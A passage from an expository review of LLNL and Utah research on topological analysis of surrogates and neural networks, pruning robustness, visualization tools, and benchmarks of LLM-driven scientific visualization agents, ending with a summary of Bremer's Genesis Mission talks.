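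Many different networks can have about the same average error, and the penalty helps choose among them. The inverse network has learned only from outputs the simulation can produce, so if the forward network predicts something physically implausible, the inverse network will probably recover the wrong inputs, and the penalty grows.

The new surrogate's images had 14% to 26% lower average squared error than those of an ordinary network of the same size. Its scalar predictions were slightly worse, though both models were nearly perfect on those. The ordinary network lacked both the pretrained autoencoder and the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

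A separate test kept the autoencoder and varied only the penalty, which reduced the error by up to about 30% when the forward network had few training samples. But the autoencoder had already been trained on the outputs of all 100,000 runs. Those outputs take the most computation to produce, so the test doesn't show that a laboratory could manage with fewer simulations.

The team also changed one input at a time and checked whether an inverse network could recover the change from the surrogate's prediction. They scored this with R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. For three of the five inputs, both surrogates scored above 0.94. For the other two, the ordinary network scored between −1.42 and −0.34, and the new surrogate between 0.53 and 0.70. These scores came from three inverse networks that had played no part in training the surrogate,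 so the new surrogate's advantage wasn't limited to the inverse network it was trained with.

The penalty also made predictions smoother, so a small change in the inputs changed the output less. Anirudh and colleagues count this as robustness. In most places it is, but a surrogate that is too smooth would be wrong where the simulation changes abruptly. An error map could have shown whether the new surrogate has this problem, which can't be determined from their averages over 10,000 test runs.

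### Finding the right two-dimensional view

Computing the topology of 8 million points takes hours, and sometimes a good flat picture is enough. *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data*, by Liu, Anirudh and colleagues (2019), with Bremer as last author, describes a faster way to find one. Standard dimension reduction tries to preserve distances between points, without using the quantity the user cares about. This method looks for the flat view in which a simple curved surface, usually a low-degree polynomial, best predicts that quantity. The view is always linear, so each axis is a weighted sum of the original variables. The journal version, *Uncovering interpretable relationships in high-dimensional scientific data through function preserving projections* (2020), explains that the view is kept linear because people can read a curved pattern on a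 flat plot but can't interpret a plot whose axes are curved.

On 1 million fusion runs, the method took 25 seconds on a laptop to find a single view that explained most of the variation in all 15 scalar outputs. After a rotation, the view's two axes corresponded to two of the five inputs. The other three inputs describe shape and mainly affect the images, so the result agreed with the known physics.

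With enough variables, some view will show a pattern by chance. To check for this, the team shuffled the output values 300 times and measured how well the method fitted the shuffled data. For one common setting, they found that a trustworthy pattern needs at least ten times as many samples as variables. On gene data with 801 samples and 20,531 variables, one version of the method separated five classes neatly in the training data but not in the test data. The shuffling check had given a p-value of 0.17, a sign that the pattern could be due to chance.

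Even the best two-dimensional view can hide a peak, as it did in the flame simulation, so the method complements the extremum graph but can't replace it.

### Error over inputs and loss over weights

Other researchers use similar topology to study how a network's loss changes as its weights change. In *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026), a software package from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Arizona State University and other institutions, each point is a slightly different network, and its height is that network's average loss over a dataset. In the LLNL maps, the network stays fixed and each point is an input, so the maps can show which experiments a surrogate gets wrong. A loss landscape can't show this because it averages over the inputs, but it may reveal how training went and whether the network will perform well on new data.

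A network may have millions of weights, so Landscaper explores only the two to five directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It looks for basins instead of peaks and summarizes them in a measure called SMAD. SMAD multiplies each basin's persistence, as a fraction of the total range of loss, by the fraction of points in the basin, then averages these products. A low value is supposed to mean a smooth landscape.

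Chen and colleagues report that SMAD was 0.13 for a well-trained image classifier, 0.23 for an undertrained one and 0.29 for an overfitted one. Among six models of chemical reactions, those with lower SMAD also tended to have lower error on data from a different source (rank correlation 0.93). But when they compared two models of molecular properties, SMAD was not significantly related to accuracy, while a simple measure of curvature was.

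The formula also has the odd consequence that a landscape with more separate basins can count as smoother. If two equal basins fill the landscape and each has a persistence of half the total range, SMAD is 0.25. With ten such basins, it is 0.05.

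## Visual tools for comparing networks, and the turn to AI agents

Two networks can be equally accurate on clean photos but respond very differently to blurred ones. Starting in 2018, several of the LLNL and Utah researchers built interactive tools that let people look inside networks and compare them.

The earliest visual tools dealt with language. A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, and related pairs of words differ in similar ways. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". In 2018, Shusen Liu, Bremer and colleagues published a viewer that drew two-dimensional plots of such analogies, tested whether each plot reflected a real pattern, and added information about uncertainty to t-SNE plots.

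NLIZE, which followed in 2019, worked with models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Users could change a word and see how the prediction changed. They could also see changes in the attention, which is the set of weights the model uses to match words across the two sentences, and edit it directly to test whether the prediction depended on it. Both tools are now mostly of historical interest, because a person could read the attention weights of a small 2019 model on one screen, but a large language model today has thousands of tables of them.

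### Measuring what pruning changes

Pruning shrinks a network by removing some of its weights, often most of them. The smaller network may do just as well on ordinary test images, but some pruning methods make it much worse on noisy or blurred ones, and a few make it better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, built a visual tool to find out why. Bremer and Pascucci are among the authors, and the journal version appeared in 2025. The study covers four ways of choosing what to remove:

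- Random pruning removes weights by chance.
- Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero.
- Gradient-based pruning removes the weights whose loss should matter least to the training error, judging by the error's slope and curvature.
- The multi-prize lottery ticket (MPT) method starts with random weights that nobody has trained. An algorithm searches for a subset that already works well and discards the rest.

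The tool analyzes the last layer before classification, where a network may represent each image with hundreds of numbers. Researchers usually view these representations with t-SNE or a similar method. Like Bremer, Li and colleagues distrust such plots because flattening loses information. A tiny shift in the representation can change a classifier's answer, so the lost detail may determine the prediction. *A Geometric Visual Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Model*, an undated poster by Li, Liu and colleagues on the same project, adds that projections distort the distances between samples.

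They therefore measure each image's position in the full space, using quantities from the formula for the classification loss. The last layer has a list of weights Wᵢ for each class i, which they call the class direction. The network combines it with the image's representation X to get a score:

score of class i = Wᵢ · X = ‖Wᵢ‖ ‖X‖ cos θᵢ

Here ‖X‖ is the length of X, and θᵢ is the angle between X and the class direction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Since the weights no longer change after training, the loss for an image depends only on the length of X and its angles to the class directions. This leads to three measures:

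- Length is ‖X‖. It mainly affects how confident the prediction is.
- Angle is the angle between X and the direction of the image's class. A small angle favors the correct answer.
- Margin is the distance from X to the nearest decision boundary: the smallest value of |(Wᵢ − Wⱼ) · X| / ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖ over all other classes j. It counts as negative if the prediction is wrong.

For example, suppose the last layer has only two dimensions, the cat direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0, 1). Two networks represent the same cat photo differently:

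| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (4, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Length | 5 | 3 |
| Angle to the cat direction | 37° | 0° |
| Margin | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 95% |

Both networks classify the photo as "cat". If noise in the photo shifts each representation by (−0.6, 0.6), network A's representation moves to (3.4, 3.6) and its answer changes to "dog", while network B's moves to (2.4, 0.6) and its answer is still "cat". Network A's answer changes because its representation, although longer, points almost midway between the two classes.

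Comparing these measures across networks takes some care. If a network multiplied its representations by 10 and divided its class weights by 10, every score would stay the same but every margin would be 10 times as large. This rescaling doesn't change angles, but angles depend on the number of dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues found that in popular trained networks, most images were more than 30° from their own class direction.

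### Why some pruned networks resist noise

Most of the visual comparisons used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The team tested both classifiers on 10,000 clean photos and on versions with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

For an overview, they described each network by 30,000 numbers, three for each photo, and placed the networks on a flat map with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They distrust this kind of projection, but they also compared some of the underlying distributions directly. On the map, networks they had retrained after magnitude pruning stayed close to the unpruned originals, while the MPT networks were far away. Gaussian blur also had nearly the same effect as zoom blur, and changes in brightness or color saturation barely differed from no corruption. Averaging over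 all 19 corruptions therefore counts some difficulties more than once.

JPEG compression lowered the unpruned VGG16's accuracy from 91% to 72%. The accuracy of an MPT version with 90% of the weights removed fell only from 91% to 83%. On photos of trucks, the unpruned network lost 10.4 percentage points, a retrained network with 90% of its weights removed lost 9.4, and the MPT network lost 2.6.

Li and colleagues see the retrained network's result as support for the idea that fewer weights make a network less sensitive to noise. But a one-point difference on 1,000 truck photos could easily be due to chance. The MPT network's advantage is much larger, and the number of weights can't explain it, since the retrained network had just as few. The MPT network's angles were larger on average but varied less, and JPEG compression hardly changed them. The team suggests adding geometric constraints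 to training but didn't try it, so the narrow range of angles may be a by-product of whatever makes MPT networks robust.

They also counted how many of each image's 95 corrupted versions (19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity) a network classified correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, this count had a correlation of −0.64 to −0.73 with angle and 0.67 to 0.72 with margin across five networks. It had no consistent relationship with length. Angle and margin also predicted which images a network would still classify correctly after magnitude pruning, though less well on simple handwritten digits. A researcher can therefore find fragile images using one network, whereas an earlier method required comparing many pruned networks.

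Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because an image the network already misclassifies has a negative margin and will usually stay misclassified after corruption. The published correlations don't include one for the network's own confidence, the simplest alternative. The four machine learning experts who guided the tool's design were coauthors, so it is unclear how useful other researchers would find it.

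Zhimin Li, Bremer and colleagues took another approach in 2023 with instance-wise linearization, which explains one prediction at a time. Many networks alternate linear steps with switches that let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. For any one image, every switch is either on or off, so the calculation reduces to a linear formula, F(x) = W · x + b, that gives each pixel's exact contribution. For example, a network that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) outputs 5 for the input (3, 1), with 6 from the first number and −1 from the second. For (1, 3), the switch is off, so the output is 0 and neither number contributes. The formula for one input may therefore not hold for a slightly different one.

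### HOLE and the shape of a layer

The pruning study's angles and margins use the class directions, so they apply only to the last layer. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) uses persistent homology, which can be applied to any layer. Athreya and Rosen are both at the University of Utah, but neither took part in the pruning study. They run labeled images through a network and treat each image's activations in a layer as a point. They track only how connected groups of points merge, because they want to know whether the network separates its classes. They acknowledge that tracking only these merges gives essentially the same groups as single-linkage clustering, a standard method. Their main addition is a set of linked views for following the groups across layers.

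HOLE uses two scores, purity and homogeneity, to choose a distance at which to display the groups. Purity is low when a group mixes classes, and homogeneity is low when a class is scattered over many groups. In an image classifier tested with 200 photos from ten classes, homogeneity stayed near 0.05 in the early and middle layers, where almost every photo was its own group. It rose to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last.

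Athreya and Rosen then stored the network's weights less precisely, as 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity in the second-to-last layer fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They interpret this as damage that barely shows up in accuracy. But the unmodified network's homogeneity was 0.77 in one analysis and 0.71 in the other, so some of the drop may reflect ordinary variation between samples.

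The HOLE paper criticizes t-SNE and UMAP for much the same reasons as Li and colleagues, and adds that their results vary between runs and depend heavily on the settings. HOLE uses a flat projection to position the points on the screen, but it finds the groups in the full space. It can examine layers that the pruning study's measures can't, though its groups are less directly connected to the prediction. Two groups may merge without changing any answer, whereas a negative margin always means an error.

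### From tools for people to agents that use tools

Someone has to operate these tools, but many scientists don't have time to learn complicated visualization software. In *AVA* (2023; journal version 2024), Liu, Miao and colleagues, with Bremer as last author, tried having a multimodal language model, which can interpret images as well as text, operate the software instead.

An autonomous visualization agent (AVA) works in a loop. The visualization program draws a picture, GPT-4 with vision assesses whether it meets the user's goal, and the agent chooses new settings. Depending on the version, the agent chooses them by applying fixed rules to the assessment or by using the model's own choice.

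The team first tested the model's visual perception, with ten trials per task. The model always detected that a scatterplot had clusters but counted them correctly only 60% of the time. In diagrams of linked nodes, it identified a node's neighbors correctly 10% of the time. The team therefore concentrated on scatterplots and three-dimensional scans.

A scan's opacity settings determine which range of values is visible. To show the arteries at the base of the brain, the rule-driven agent moved through the range step by step, switched to half steps once the arteries were recognizable, and stopped when they were clear. The model-driven agent first used a histogram of the values to skip the background. When asked to find a lobster inside a teapot, it found the teapot first, recognized that this was the wrong object, and tried other values until the lobster appeared.

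The agent was less successful at tuning t-SNE and UMAP. With one setting to adjust, it improved the separation of several classes in UMAP but had no clear advantage in t-SNE. With up to five settings, its suggestions went back and forth. An agent used this way may also keep adjusting a projection until it shows attractive clusters that don't exist in the original data. The team held out the true classes to check for this, but a scientist exploring new data may not have them.

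*ParaView-MCP* (Liu, Miao and Bremer, 2025) connects a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to ParaView, a widely used program for scientific visualization. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to other software. The agent receives the current picture, the results of its commands and a list of the loaded data. The user and the agent can work in the same session, but the agent doesn't receive the user's mouse clicks.

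The agent can load data, apply filters, change colors and opacity, adjust the view and export results, but only through functions the team wrote for it. Liu and colleagues considered letting it write and run its own code, which would have been more flexible, but decided this would make the agent less safe and its results harder to repeat. They also tried an agent that used the mouse and keyboard, but each step took 10 to 20 seconds.

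ParaView-MCP corrects itself by looking at the new picture after each change. In one demonstration, it adjusted a surface until the surface's area was about half the original. In another, a user asked for a bonsai tree with green leaves and a brown base, and the agent reversed the colors. It fixed them only after the user pointed out that the leaves had lower density. Sometimes it alternated between several wrong color schemes and never found the right one. The tests consisted of demonstrations like these and informal comments from two experts who had never used ParaView, so they don't show how often the agent succeeds.

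### How well visualization agents work

Later evaluations provide those numbers. Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SciVisAgentBench*, assembled 108 visualization tasks and compared specialized agents with general coding agents, which write their own scripts. Liu and Miao, who built ParaView-MCP, are among the authors. These are the average results on the ParaView tasks:

| Agent | Model | Score out of 100 | Runs without an execution error |
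|---|---|---|---|
| ParaView-MCP | GPT-5.2 | 24.6 | 47% |
| ParaView-MCP | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 53% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 95% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6 | 98% |

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the pictures against reference images and criteria that experts had written. In a separate check, its scores correlated at 0.81 with those of human experts, after the team excluded two of the twelve experts for disagreeing with the rest. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the overall pattern was similar when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

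A fixed set of functions can work well if it covers the task. On microscope images, a specialized agent using GPT-5.2 scored 66.7, ahead of both coding agents. On topology tasks, however, Codex scored 76.4 and the specialized agent about 32. All the agents struggled to identify unknown objects in scans. The best average score was 43.3, and no agent succeeded in all three attempts on more than 19% of these tasks.

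Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, ran agents ten times on each of 15 ParaView tasks. ParaView-MCP scored 30.5 and Codex 69.0, but Codex read about five times as much text per task, which makes it more expensive. Agents that used the mouse and keyboard scored below 20 on whole tasks but completed 60% to 65% of steps when they started each one from a correct state, so much of their difficulty came from planning and accumulated errors. Both evaluations used models that companies have since replaced, so current agents may do considerably better.

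*Toward AI VIS Co-Scientists* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Bremer coauthored, describes a system built on the coding agent Codex that designs an entire interactive visualization from a dataset and a description of the task. Separate agents examine the data, plan the design, build difficult views and test the result in a web browser. They pass written reports to one another, so a person can trace their decisions.

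The team tested the system on past contests for human visualization researchers. For a contest about recycled aluminum, it worked for about two hours with data on 324,632 possible alloys. It discovered that the documentation pointed to an outdated file, found the right one and built a set of linked views. Its evaluation agent passed the result on every criterion. Five researchers from the author team were more critical. They gave it 4.2 out of 5 for supporting the contest's tasks but 3.8 for its choice of visual displays, and they noted missing legends and unclear colors. All five agreed that the tool showed the trade-off between strength and thermal or electrical performance. They gave it an average of only 2.4 for another relationship that the contest winners had reported, between one ingredient and the amounts of copper, titanium and zinc.

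The system had the most trouble with three-dimensional views. Its screenshots can show whether a picture appears, but they reveal little about whether a series of rotations and selections helps a scientist understand the data.

### Bremer's role in the Genesis Mission

Bremer's public talks now concern AI agents on a much larger scale. In 2025 he gave a talk titled *A National Security AI Platform* as deputy director of LLNL's AI Innovation Incubator, which brings together AI researchers from the laboratory, industry and universities. By February 2026, when he gave another talk with the same title, he was its director. He also led a group at the Center for Applied Scientific Computing. The slides mostly describe plans of the US Department of Energy and its laboratories, so they are better evidence of the program's position than of Bremer's personal views.

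The 2025 slides call for a "Manhattan Project II" to give the United States a lasting advantage in AI for science and national security. In the 2026 slides, the program is called the Genesis Mission. It is meant to connect commercial AI models with the department's supercomputers, scientific data, laboratories and factories. Brian Spears of LLNL is the technical director, and Bremer isn't on the list of technical leaders.

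The plan has three stages:

- In fiscal year 2026, the platform should run workflows of several hundred agents, some lasting for days, and undergo a security review.
- In 2027, the workflows should steer themselves through repeated cycles of design, simulation and experiment.
- In 2028, agents should run whole facilities, and scientific productivity should double.

The slides don't explain how the program would measure that doubling. Another of the 2028 goals, "Expansion of scale", still has the note "better define this".

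Some of the 2025 slides are close to Bremer's earlier research. They predict that large language models won't meet many of the needs of scientific simulation, and call for advances in surrogate models, failure detection, validation and uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result may be from the truth. The 2026 slides also list uncertainty quantification among the platform's tasks. Neither set mentions an interpretability method, but slides this brief could easily omit methods the program uses.
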